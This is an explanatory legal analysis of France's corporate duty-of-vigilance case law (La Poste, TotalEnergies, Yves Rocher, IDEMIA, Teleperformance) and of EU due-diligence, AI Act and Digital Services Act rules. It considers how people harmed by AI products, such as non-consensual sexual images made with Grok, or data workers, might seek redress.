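The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *French Duty of Vigilance* (2026) listed 16 suits under the law against 11 companies as of 19 March 2026. The table adds the judgment on TotalEnergies' climate plan, which came three months later.

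| Outcome | Suits | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment on the merits | 4 | La Poste, SNCF, Yves Rocher, TotalEnergies (climate) |
| Dismissal on procedural grounds | 2 | TotalEnergies (first Uganda suit), Suez |
| Agreement on a revised plan | 1 | Idemia |
| Pending as of March 2026 | 9 | BNP Paribas (three suits), TotalEnergies (two), Carrefour, Casino, Danone, EDF |

The list leaves out formal notices that never led to a lawsuit, so it understates how often people have used the law. Some companies may have improved their plans after a notice without going to court.

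Many early suits failed before a court examined the company's plan. In October 2019, six campaign groups sued TotalEnergies over an oil project in Uganda and Tanzania. The court dismissed the case in February 2023 because the groups' final claims differed too much from those in their formal notice. This rule is hard for claimants to satisfy because a company publishes a new plan every year while the case is under way. Judges also rejected suits against EDF over a wind farm in Mexico, against Suez over contaminated drinking water in Chile, and against TotalEnergies over climate change. Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024) attributes the Suez dismissal and one of the TotalEnergies dismissals to problems with the formal notice.

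On 18 June 2024, the Paris appeal court revived the EDF case and the TotalEnergies climate case but upheld the dismissal of the Suez case. In the climate case, it let four associations and the City of Paris continue but excluded other claimants, including 11 municipalities and a region, for lack of standing. A general concern about a company's conduct therefore isn't always enough to bring a claim.

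A claim that gets past these obstacles can still fail. Two trade unions argued that the railway company SNCF had ignored the effects of breaking up its freight subsidiary, including job losses and more lorries on the road. On 13 February 2025 the court rejected their claim because they had not provided sufficiently detailed and concrete evidence that SNCF needed to update its map. Documented incidents would therefore help someone who wants an AI developer to add a harm to its map. They could be hard to get for harms that leave few traces, such as images shared in private chat groups.

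The latest judgment on the merits is in the TotalEnergies climate case. The oil company's plan covered emissions from its own operations but not those from customers burning its fuel. According to the Paris Court of Justice's *Judgment delivered on 25 June 2026* (2026), TotalEnergies argued that it doesn't control its customers, and that judges may check whether a plan is complete but may not dictate its content. The public prosecutor joined the case and argued that the law does not cover climate change.

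The judges disagreed with both on the scope of the law. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports that they found the plan incomplete and gave TotalEnergies six months to add customers' emissions to its map and include measures to prevent and reduce the harm. TotalEnergies has appealed. If the ruling stands, a company may have to map harm from customers' use of its products as well as harm from making them.

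### Documents and conduct

These cases don't prove that anyone is safer. The La Poste rulings don't record whether subcontracted workers now have better conditions, and nearly five years passed between Sud-PTT's first notice and the appeal ruling. In the climate case, judgment came seven years after the formal notice. Verfassungsblog points out that the court did not order TotalEnergies to stop drilling or to cut production by a set percentage. On this evidence, French judges have mostly corrected documents and left companies to decide how to behave.

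The judges hold that the risk map governs every later measure. Supplier checks have to follow it, preventive action has to suit the risks in it, and monitoring has to show whether that action works. In La Poste's case, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris agreed with the union that the company's preventive measures were not "suitable" in the legal sense. La Poste had not analysed how subcontracting led to illegal employment, so nobody could judge what would prevent it. The tribunal said that once a company has identified such a risk, a court can order it to devise more concrete and effective measures, though the company still chooses which ones.

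A precise map also makes it harder for a company to claim later that it could not have foreseen a harm. Gaps in the map can be costly too. In March 2026, the court ordered Yves Rocher to compensate workers of a subsidiary that its plans had left out.

The judges' reasoning is sound, but it only helps people if someone follows up on the ruling. Sud-PTT would have to study La Poste's new map, show that the measures don't match it, send another notice and perhaps sue again. Few unions or campaign groups have the resources to do that often. The delay would be worse for an AI product, since a developer could replace its model many times before a court ruled on the first map.

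The TotalEnergies case may avoid part of this problem. According to Notre Affaire à Tous (2026), one of the claimants, the court has postponed its decision on specific measures until the company completes its plan, and could still order some without the claimants having to start again. The new map will have affected what the company does if the judges reject measures that are too weak for the risks it identifies. If they accept whatever TotalEnergies proposes, it will be much harder to answer the criticism that they police documents.

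## When a faulty risk map leads to compensation

France's duty-of-vigilance law also requires a company to pay for harm that proper vigilance would have prevented. The Paris court of first instance ordered the first such payment on 12 March 2026, in a ruling against Laboratoires de Biologie Végétale Yves Rocher, the parent company of a French cosmetics group. The company's risk map had left out the group's subsidiaries, one of which had dismissed workers for joining a union. The case did not involve AI, but the judges had to decide when an omission from a risk map counts as a cause of harm, and someone harmed by an AI system would face the same question.

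### The dismissals at Gebze

According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026), in 2012 the parent company bought 51 per cent of two Turkish companies that made and sold Flormar cosmetics. One of them, Kosan Kozmetik, ran a factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. The founder's two sons kept the other 49 per cent and continued to manage the business. In January 2018 the union Petrol-İş began a membership drive at the factory. By 3 April it had signed up 157 of the 379 workers and won official recognition, which Kosan challenged in court.

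Kosan had dismissed the first twelve workers on 23 March. By September it had dismissed 132 union members, about 30 per cent of its staff. Turkish labour inspectors reported in June that the employer was oppressing the union. The parent company then commissioned an audit, which found signs that suspected union members had been watched and that workers had been moved between the two companies to keep the union below the threshold for recognition. On 8 March 2019 Kosan settled with 126 of the dismissed workers, but it kept dismissing union members until July.

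Petrol-İş and two French associations, Sherpa and ActionAid France, sent the parent company a formal notice in April 2020. They sued in March 2022 together with 34 former employees, and another 47 joined in May 2023. The plaintiffs initially asked the court to award damages and order a better vigilance plan, but they dropped the request for a better plan after the group sold the Turkish companies in 2024.

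### French law for harm in Turkey

Under the EU's Rome II regulation, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. The company therefore argued for Turkish law and its two-year time limit. If the two years ran from the dismissals, every claim would have expired before the suit began.

The regulation makes an exception for national rules that a state considers crucial to its public interests. The judges found that the vigilance law qualifies because the French Parliament meant it to prevent disasters abroad, such as Rana Plaza, and to obtain redress for their victims. The company had also made the decisions about its plan in France. Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen regard this as the close connection that the exception requires, in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*.

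The French time limit for such claims is five years. Five claimants had lost their jobs in March 2018 and joined the suit more than five years later. The court counted the five years from June 2020, when the company published its plans for 2017 and 2018, because the workers could not have known before then what the plans left out. The company's late publication therefore extended the time in which people could sue it.

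The judges also held that a claim for damages needs no prior formal notice. A person who wants only compensation therefore does not have to meet the requirement that defeated several earlier suits.

### The fault in the map

The court held the parent company responsible for a failing in the vigilance plans, not for the dismissals as such. When the Constitutional Council reviewed the law in 2017, it said that a company is liable only for its own failings, and only if they directly caused the damage.

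In its 2017 plan, the group rated its suppliers on the environment, health, safety, human rights and fundamental freedoms, but did not analyse its own subsidiaries. The 2018 plan, drawn up in 2019, kept the same structure even though the group had by then spent months dealing with the crisis in Gebze. In it, the group promised to extend the system to brands such as Flormar by 2021, but only for risks in what those brands bought.

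The company replied that it had followed a risk-based approach. It said that no company can cover everything at once, so it had started with suppliers, where it thought the risks were highest and where it had the least visibility, and had added its own operations from 2019. Principle 24 of the UN Guiding Principles allows companies to set priorities, but a company has to examine its subsidiaries before it can know that their risks are lower. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), the judges accepted prioritisation in principle but found that the company had overlooked clear internal warnings and that its method did not show how it had chosen its top risks.

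In June 2020 the company's own auditors wrote that the plan dealt mainly with the supply chain because the group considered the risks in its own operations to be lower. They cited the conflict in Turkey as a reason to doubt that assessment. The company pointed to the code of conduct it had sent to its Turkish staff in 2017 and to the measures it took after the dismissals. The court held that neither could make up for the missing analysis.

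### The 81 former employees

Most of the former employees lost before the judges considered what had happened to them.

| Situation | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Had signed the 2019 settlement | 72 | Claim inadmissible |
| Had already won compensation in Turkey | 1 | Claim rejected |
| Submitted an identity card but no statement about the dismissal | 2 | Claim rejected |
| Showed that Kosan dismissed them for union membership | 6 | €8,000 each |

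The 72 workers argued that the parent company had not signed the settlement and that its failure of vigilance was a separate wrong. But under French case law, a company that did not sign a settlement may rely on the fact that someone gave up a right in it. The workers had declared that Kosan owed them nothing more, and the court found no proof that the parent company's failure had caused them further harm.

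In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (2026), Pınar Kara, a lawyer who specialises in business and human rights, calls this the most dangerous part of the judgment. Kosan owed the workers severance and wages under Turkish employment law, while the parent company owed them vigilance under French law. Kara finds it especially hard to see how an employment settlement could compensate for violating a fundamental right. Workers who have just lost their income will often take the money on offer, because a French lawsuit takes years and may fail. The court could have addressed its legitimate concern about paying twice for one loss by subtracting what each worker had already received.

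The six successful claimants described the pressure in detail. A logistics worker said a director had offered her a promotion if she left the union. She refused, and Kosan dismissed her in April 2019. A driver handed out union leaflets during breaks in late June 2019, and managers called him in a week later. The court believed these accounts because the inspectors' report and the company's own audit supported them. It rejected the claims of sex discrimination and of damage to health and safety, which only the workers' statements supported.

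### Would better vigilance have prevented the dismissals?

The vigilance law makes a company pay for the harm that compliance "would have made it possible to avoid". The parent company said local managers had decided on the dismissals and concealed them. It argued that a better plan would at most have raised the chance of preventing them. French courts can treat such a case as a lost chance and award a fraction of the loss equal to the chance lost. If better vigilance would have had a 30 per cent chance of saving someone's job and the full loss was €8,000, the award would be €2,400. The company added that the claimants had given the court no basis for estimating that chance.

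The judges rejected this argument and awarded full compensation, mainly because of what the parent company had known. Before the 2012 purchase, the consultancy Mercer had warned it that Turkish companies tended to keep unions out to avoid collective agreements, and had named Petrol-İş as the union it would probably face. Reports by the International Labour Organization described frequent attacks on union freedom in Turkish workplaces. The judges also rejected the claim that local managers had concealed the dismissals, because e-mails the company itself had submitted showed that in early April 2018 it knew about the union and Kosan's campaign against it.

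The e-mails show concern about "a risk of a 40% increase in labour costs". So the group had noticed the union within months and estimated its possible cost to the company, while the plan that was supposed to list dangers to people did not mention the workers. This is an unusually clear record of a company treating an event as a risk to itself and not as harm to people.

The judges also relied on the company's statement that it had responded to the crisis at once, with an action plan in June 2018 and a change of management. They took this as an admission that the company had the power and the means to intervene. They concluded from the company's knowledge and power that taking the risk seriously would have prevented the dismissals up to 2019.

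### Criticism of the causal reasoning

Bright and colleagues report substantial criticism from legal scholars on two points. First, the scholars say the court comes close to presuming causation, because when a company has left a serious risk off its map, the judges assume that mapping it would have prevented the harm. The judges did not specify what the company would have done differently, or when.

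One of the six workers lost his job on 23 March 2018, before the 2017 plan went to shareholders on 7 May and before the e-mails. His case therefore rests on the 2012 audit and the public reports. When Kosan dismissed the other five in 2019, the parent company knew about the conflict and had already intervened. That intervention didn't save their jobs, so it is not obvious that an entry in a plan would have.

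But the law requires suitable preventive action as well as a map, so the court has to ask what would have happened if the company had done both. Otherwise a company could escape liability by arguing that it would have ignored its own map. The parent company held a majority of the shares and had brought the Turkish companies under direct group control, so it could probably have stopped dismissals in 2019 if it had insisted. This reasoning is weaker for the man dismissed in March 2018, whose case might have been better described as a lost chance.

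The second criticism is that the court treated the company's efforts to repair the harm as evidence against it. A company that audits a site, replaces managers and negotiates with victims shows that it could have acted earlier, so its lawyers might advise it to do less next time.

That danger seems modest in this case. The company brought up its response in its own defence, and the judges mostly accepted its account. It also gained far more from the settlement than it lost through this inference, because the settlement stopped 72 claims that would have cost it €576,000 at €8,000 each. The danger may be greater for audits carried out before any harm, since a company that never commissions one has no warning in its files. But the court also counted published reports as warnings, so avoiding audits would give a company only limited protection.

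Claimants still have to prove the fault, the harm and the link between them, as Wolters Kluwer's *(Beyond) cosmetic compliance?* points out. The judgment makes that link easier to prove for claimants who can show what the company knew.

### What €8,000 is worth to each side

The judgment awarded each of the six workers €8,000, made up of €5,000 for the violation of their union rights and €3,000 for lost income. The court's press release, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026), instead gives €8,000 as the total for all the former employees. The women had asked for €70,000 each and the men for €45,000 each. The court said it had considered wages and length of service, yet it gave the same amount to a man hired in 2009 and one hired in 2015. Petrol-İş received €40,000, and each of the two associations received the symbolic euro it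 had asked for.

One of the six, a cleaner, was earning 2,020 Turkish lira a month (about €340 at the time) when he lost his job in January 2019. His €8,000 is nearly two years' pay, but the €3,000 for lost income covers only about nine months. He said in his statement that he had been out of work for two and a half years because nobody wanted to hire a man of 55. The money came seven years after his dismissal. The logistics worker who refused the promotion had sued in Turkey, lost, and had to pay the other side's legal costs.

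The company owes €88,002 in awards, or about €97,000 including €1,000 in legal costs for each successful claimant. As a rough comparison, if all 379 workers had earned what the cleaner did, their pay would have come to about €1.5 million a year, and the feared 40 per cent rise in labour costs would have added about €620,000 a year. A manager who looked only at these figures would have found it cheaper to break the union and pay the damages. In terms of the loss formula, the judgment raises the chance that a court will act but leaves the cost of losing very low.

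The comparison omits the settlement payments, four years of legal fees and any sales the group lost through bad publicity, so the dismissals cost the group more than €97,000. Without the settlement, the damages would also have been much higher, since €8,000 for each of the 81 claimants comes to €648,000. *France* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, nevertheless describes the total as minimal, and a statement published by World March of Women (2026) calls the judgment "a partial victory".

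It is unclear whether an appeal is pending. Gibson Dunn wrote on 25 March 2026 that the group was still reviewing the ruling and would then decide whether to appeal. Völkerrechtsblog still treated the question as open in May, and Bright and colleagues, writing on 1 August, mention no appeal. The company has to pay in the meantime because the court made its orders enforceable even if there is an appeal, as the union federation IndustriALL notes in *French court holds Yves Rocher accountable for workers' rights violations in Türkiye* (2026).

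### A known misuse missing from an AI developer's map

No French court has applied this reasoning to AI. It might apply to a case in which the developer of the image generator is a French company large enough for the law to cover and the woman in the photograph lives abroad. Her location shouldn't matter, given how the court treated the harm in Turkey. She would still have to prove the equivalent of what the workers proved.

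| What the workers showed | What she would need to show |
|---|---|
| The map left out subsidiaries | The map leaves out sexual edits of real people's photographs |
| An audit, public reports and e-mails had warned the parent company | Test results, complaints or staff messages had warned the developer before someone made her image |
| Other documents confirmed why Kosan dismissed them | This generator made the image, and it harmed her |
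| The parent company could intervene in Turkey | The developer could have blocked such edits or withdrawn the feature |

Her first difficulty is that a user asked for the image. A developer doesn't control its users the way the group controlled the Turkish factory it owned. TotalEnergies' appeal in the climate case may settle how much this matters. According to La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026), the company argues that the law does not cover consumers' use of its products. Even if TotalEnergies wins, she could argue that the harm in her case arises at least partly from the developer's own activity, because the generator makes the image on the developer's computers, whereas a driver burns fuel in his own car.

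Evidence of what the developer knew would be harder to get. The workers benefited from e-mails and an audit that the company had submitted. Here, the most useful records would be internal tests of how often the generator undresses people, which the developer has little reason to volunteer. Press reports about similar tools could serve the same purpose as the labour organisation's reports, but they would be weaker evidence about this particular generator. Complaints from other women would help more, especially if the women kept dated copies.

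A later fix might show that the developer had the power to prevent the harm. If it switched off edits of real people's photographs within a week of a scandal, it could presumably have done so a month earlier. The fix would be weaker evidence if it depended on a newly invented filter. The Yves Rocher judges did not have to consider this problem, because replacing a factory's managers requires no new technology. But a developer can nearly always withdraw a feature, and one that kept it running while waiting for a better filter would have to defend that choice.

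The argument about a lost chance is stronger for AI than it was for the factory, because a stranger who cannot use one image generator may find another, whereas Kosan's workers would have kept their jobs if their one employer had not dismissed them. If a filter would have stopped 90 per cent of such requests, and half of the users it stopped would have made the image elsewhere, the woman would have had a 45 per cent chance of being spared. A court that valued her harm at €8,000 could award her the full amount, following the Yves Rocher judgment, or €3,600 for the lost chance. The smaller sum is easier to defend if the stranger was determined to make the image, and the larger one if he used the tool only because it was one click away under her photograph.

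She should also be careful about early offers. If a subsidiary of the developer paid her a small sum soon after she complained to give up all claims over the images, the parent company could probably rely on that release, as Yves Rocher's parent company did. By the time she learned from internal documents that the developer had known about the misuse, she might have no claim left.

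## Which AI harms due-diligence law and AI law can reach

The French vigilance law covers only large companies established in France, so it misses most developers of image generators. The cases closest to AI so far involve a maker of biometric equipment and an employer of data workers. EU rules on AI and online platforms apply to many more developers, but an affected person can do less with them.

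### IDEMIA and Kenya's digital identity system

In 2018 IDEMIA, a French biometrics company, agreed to supply equipment for a digital identity system in Kenya. The government planned to give everyone a number that they would need for public services. The Kenya Human Rights Commission, a campaign group that later sued IDEMIA, feared that people from marginalised communities who struggle to register could lose access to those services, and that the state could use the central store of biometric data for surveillance. In 2020 a Kenyan court ordered the government to create a constitutionally sound legal framework before putting the system into operation.

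The Commission, the Nubian Rights Forum in Kenya and Data Rights in France sent IDEMIA formal notices in January 2021 and April 2022. In July 2022 they asked the Paris court to order IDEMIA to assess the risks inherent in its products and plan measures against them. Their lawyers said the company's vigilance plan did not consider the dangers of using its technology.

The claimants worried mainly about what a customer, the Kenyan government, could do with IDEMIA's equipment. A developer whose face recognition software helps police track dissidents is in a similar position, so a ruling would have mattered a great deal for AI. But the suit led to mediation, and the judges never had to decide whether the vigilance law covers harm from a customer's use of a product.

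IDEMIA agreed to amend its vigilance plan. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan NGOs and IDEMIA settle over digital ID systems human rights risks*, the new version has stronger safeguards against harm from governments' use of its products. The claimants gave mixed reactions in the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements in settlement*. Shafi Ali Hussein of the Nubian Rights Forum welcomed the longer section on digital identity and said IDEMIA had accepted several but not all of the groups' comments. Damaris Onyancha, the Commission's legal officer, called the agreement "still far from what we hoped for". The two sides did not agree on key provisions about people whom a digital identity system might exclude, although the risk of exclusion was one of the main reasons for the suit.

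Mediation let the groups talk directly with IDEMIA, and the La Poste ruling suggests that a judge would not have ordered the company to consult them on its risk map. However, a settlement binds nobody else, so the next group to sue a seller of surveillance software will have to argue from the beginning that the seller's risk map should cover a customer's conduct.

### Data workers at Teleperformance

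Teleperformance, a French group also known as TP, is one of the largest contractors that label data and moderate content for AI developers and social networks. It has more than 400,000 employees, according to Afriques en Lutte's *Kenya : un internationalisme concret*, an article on an activist website.

On 9 September 2026, CGT-FAPT, a French federation of postal and telecoms workers, and two Kenyan organisations, the Data Labelers Association and The Oversight Lab, sent the group's parent company a formal notice under the vigilance law. Their statement, *Mise en demeure de Teleperformance sur le devoir de vigilance* (CGT-FAPT, 2026), calls this the first such notice in Europe to the parent of a major company in the AI supply chain. *IA : trois mesures urgentes pour protéger les travailleurs de la donnée* (2024) had already argued that the law could be a powerful tool for French unions to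 help data workers, since it gives unions standing to sue.

The organisations interviewed current and former employees in Nairobi who moderated content for a social network. The moderators described sleep problems, exhaustion, depression and addiction, and said they could not get the images out of their minds. Many of the group's employees in Nairobi are migrants from other African countries. Several workers also said that Teleperformance had not renewed their contracts after they joined protests over working conditions. The protests followed the death of their colleague Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi in 2025. The notice also covers data annotation for AI, but the published testimony is mostly about moderation, so there is less public evidence about annotators.

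The five demands closely follow the five parts of a vigilance plan. Teleperformance should

1. identify the specific risks to data workers in each activity and subsidiary, and rank them by severity;
2. assess conditions on site regularly, in consultation with unions;
3. reduce workers' exposure to violent content, pay decent wages, respect migrants' and union rights, and provide independent psychological care, if necessary after the contract ends, as well as remedy for workers already harmed;
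4. set up an alert mechanism that workers can use without fear of reprisals;
5. check whether these measures work.

The organisations also want Teleperformance to press its clients, including the large social networks and AI companies, not to make commercial demands that damage workers' health. This may be the hardest of the organisations' demands to enforce, because the vigilance law covers a company's suppliers and subcontractors, whereas the AI companies are Teleperformance's customers. The claimants could reply that the harm occurs in Teleperformance's own subsidiary, and that preventing it means refusing contracts with impossible targets.

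Teleperformance did not respond when Radio France Internationale asked about the notice, according to the broadcaster's report, republished by allAfrica as *Kenya* (2026). The company had answered similar criticism in *Téléperformance response re working conditions for content moderators* (2025), saying that licensed psychologists oversee support for moderators, that support continues after people leave, and that it employs its workers legally. Mercy Mutemi, president of The Oversight Lab, told the broadcaster she had e-mails showing that the company had told immigration officials its recruits were coming for training, not work. No court has tested that allegation in the French case.

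Psychological support may exist, as one side says, and still fail, as the other says. Afriques en Lutte reports that moderators have a few dozen seconds to decide which rule applies to a post, and that seeing the company psychologist takes time out of their working day. Counting psychologists would show little about whether moderators get help, much as La Poste's audit figures did not show whether its measures prevented harm.

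An older version of the company's risk map had a different weakness from La Poste's. The human rights map described in Teleperformance (2023) assessed the right kind of risk, since it rated the likelihood of harm and its impact on people. But it relied partly on a human rights index for whole countries, so a moderator who watches killings all day would get the same country score as a colleague in the same building who answers calls about phone bills. The claimants are challenging the 2026 plan, which may use a different method.

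The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in July 2019 that the French association Sherpa and the union federation UNI had sent Teleperformance an earlier notice over its plan, and that the company had promised an enhanced plan for that September. Under the new notice, Teleperformance has until about 9 December 2026 to comply, after which the organisations can ask the Paris court for an order. The parties could also reach an agreement through mediation.

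Even a complete victory would reach only part of the AI industry. An AI developer can serve millions of people with a few hundred employees, far below the French law's employee threshold. The largest developers have enough staff, but most are headquartered in the United States. The law is therefore better suited to people who label data for a large French contractor than to people harmed by the finished model.

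### The EU directive after the Omnibus cuts

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require large companies across the EU, including some headquartered elsewhere, to carry out due diligence. It entered into force in July 2024, but the EU reopened it within months under a simplification package called Omnibus I. The amendments took effect on 18 March 2026. Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law and must apply it from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026). The duty to publish an annual statement starts later.

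An EU company falls under the directive if it has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. A non-EU company falls under it if its turnover within the EU is above €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people it employs. This difference matters for AI developers, who can earn a lot with few staff. The directive would cover an American developer with 2,000 employees and €2 billion in EU sales, but not a European developer with the same number of employees and €3 billion in sales.

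The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)* (2026) cites an estimate by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, that 2,907 companies meet the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them headquartered outside the EU. The amendments cut the directive's scope by about 70 per cent.

The directive should help data workers more than people harmed by an AI system's users. Companies have to examine their own operations, their subsidiaries and their "chain of activities". The chain includes suppliers that help develop a product or service, so an American developer could have to look at conditions at its labelling contractor in Nairobi. It also includes certain distribution, transport and storage of the product, but not what customers do with it. The woman in the photograph would again have to argue that making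 her image was part of the developer's own operations. The directive does cover her type of harm, since its list of protected rights includes privacy and reputation.

The largest loss for affected people is in their right to compensation. The original directive required every member state to let people claim damages when a company intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end harm. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) reports that the amendments removed this EU-wide liability and the requirement to review how well the liability rules work. Each country now decides whether to impose such liability. France can keep the liability rule under which the Yves Rocher workers won, but a data worker suing a developer based elsewhere in the EU may have no equivalent claim.

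The amendments also make foreign claims harder to bring. The former employees in Turkey could sue in Paris within the longer French time limit only because the court applied French law. The original directive would have similarly made its liability rules override foreign law, and would have required states to let unions and campaign groups sue on a victim's behalf under reasonable conditions. Preferred by Nature's *Breakdown* (2025), an analysis of the provisional agreement, lists the protections that survived, which are a minimum of five years to claim damages and a requirement that the cost of a case not be prohibitive. These protections help only where national law gives someone a claim.

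The duty to consult stakeholders has also narrowed. Companies must still consult them when identifying and ranking harms, drawing up action plans and deciding on remedies, but no longer before suspending a business relationship or when choosing indicators to monitor progress. La Poste's choice of figures suggests that it is a mistake to leave affected people out of choosing indicators. Preferred by Nature adds that the definition of a stakeholder no longer expressly mentions consumers or national human rights institutions.

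Companies now have to check every five years, instead of every year, how well their due diligence works. A developer releasing a new model each month would put out 60 between scheduled checks. It would still have to act earlier if new risks arose or it had reasonable grounds to think its measures had stopped working. But someone has to notice those grounds, and the yearly check was one way to do so.

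Under the directive, companies still rank harms by severity and likelihood, and they won't be penalised for leaving a less significant harm unaddressed because of that ranking. This is consistent with the UN Guiding Principles as long as companies rank the harms honestly. National authorities will be able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for other failures, according to the European Parliament. The original text required each country's maximum fine to be at least 5 per cent.

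### Germany's record

Germany's supply-chain law relies on public enforcement, and a breach does not in itself give a harmed person a claim for damages. The law has covered companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany since 2023, and those with at least 1,000 since 2024. An affected person can ask the federal office BAFA to investigate, and BAFA can fine the largest companies up to 2 per cent of their turnover for some violations. In the law's first year, BAFA carried out 486 checks, received 38 complaints and imposed no fines. It may have wanted to advise companies before punishing them. But in September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations, and BAFA then stopped checking companies' reports.

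### What the AI Act lets an affected person do

Due diligence law covers harm from almost any business activity, while the EU's AI Act regulates particular kinds of AI. Both can be judged by whose harm a company must assess and what the people at risk can do about it.

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, even if nobody sues. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and welfare. The developer must consider the system's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and possible harm to children and other vulnerable groups.

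Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A danger that no design change can remove could therefore drop out of the assessment, even though it may be the best reason not to release the system. The developer also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and an affected person has no right to take part in that judgement or to read the assessment.

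Article 27 applies to organisations that use certain high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using the system, they must assess its impact on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups could suffer, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. This comes closer to due diligence than anything else in the Act. The Act's preamble encourages involving representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not oblige a welfare office, for example, to consult applicants. The office must send the results to a regulator and, as a public authority, put a summary in an EU database.

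The Act gives people a more direct role after a decision. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role. A family whose welfare payments had stopped could learn that a risk score contributed, and use the explanation in an appeal. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act, whether or not they used the system. The regulator has to take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the person to a decision on it.

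Most of this will come later than planned. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, part of a separate package, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems such as those used in hiring and welfare. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

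France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) criticised the plans for this package in its *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026), adopted unanimously on 25 June. It complained that the discussions were rushed and involved neither a public consultation nor an impact assessment. It also pointed to a proposal to stop requiring developers to register systems that they themselves consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Registration matters to outsiders because they can hardly dispute a classification they don't know about.

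The delay makes little difference to the woman in the photograph, because an image generator isn't normally a high-risk system. Articles 9, 27 and 86 therefore don't protect her, but she can complain under Article 85 if the developer breaks another part of the Act.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the Union. Developers of these models must always assess the same four kinds of risk as in OpenAI's newer framework, including weapons and loss of control.

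They must also look for other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. The code mentions non-consensual intimate images as an example to consider, and xAI signed this chapter but not the ones on transparency and copyright. The woman's case therefore seems to fall within the code, but the developer decides whether a risk is systemic, and it could argue that sexual images don't depend on advanced capabilities because cruder tools can make them too. The Act's definition gives this argument some support, although a popular chatbot makes the abuse much easier than those tools do.

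An affected person has almost no role in this process. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model have a right to complain to the AI Office about its developer. People harmed by the model have no equivalent right, though they can still write to the office.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

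Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and serious damage to people's physical or mental wellbeing. The platforms and search engines must consider how severe and how likely each risk is, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks.

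X has to make this assessment, which on paper covers harm to people. CNCDH calls the first published reports an important step towards transparency but considers that they cover too little of how a service's design creates risk. It cites civil society groups that found the reports relied mostly on information already public and concentrated on content moderation. The main social networks listed damage to users' health as a systemic risk without measuring how much their own services contributed to it. A platform could likewise describe sexual image abuse as a problem of the internet and list its moderators without testing its own image editor.

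The platforms also use different methods, definitions and data, so readers can't compare their reports. CNCDH wants the Commission to prescribe a common method, and it wants platforms to prove that their safeguards work before anyone suffers harm. The second proposal would address the same problem as the French ranking of gross risk.

Anyone can report an illegal image to a platform, with or without an account. But only people who use the service, or organisations acting for them, have the right under the Act to complain to a national regulator that the platform has broken its duties. The woman in the photograph has that right for the network where she posted her picture. She may not have it for a network she doesn't use, even if people circulate the image there.

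### Grok as a test case

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate does not show how many depicted real people who had not consented, but even a small share would mean a very large number of women.

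X had strong reason to assess this danger before release. Apps that undress people were already notorious, and X was putting a similar ability directly under people's posts. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to determine whether X had assessed Grok's image functions and sent the Commission a report before introducing them in the EU. Failing to do so could be a breach regardless of how people used the functions. Opening proceedings doesn't establish that X broke the law.

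Earlier that month the Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. A regulator can demand such documents, but the women in the images would not automatically get to see them.

Other authorities investigated similar questions under different laws. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January that covered whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change. Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry in February, partly into whether X had assessed the effects on people's personal data. Data protection law suits third parties well because it protects anyone whose data a company processes, customer or not, and lets them demand erasure and claim compensation.

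Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. CNCDH reports that they widened the inquiry after complaints that Grok had spread Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Investigators searched X's French offices on 3 February. If the case reached a criminal trial, victims could claim damages in the same proceedings. They can't do that in the Commission's investigation, and any fine under the Digital Services Act would go to the EU's budget.

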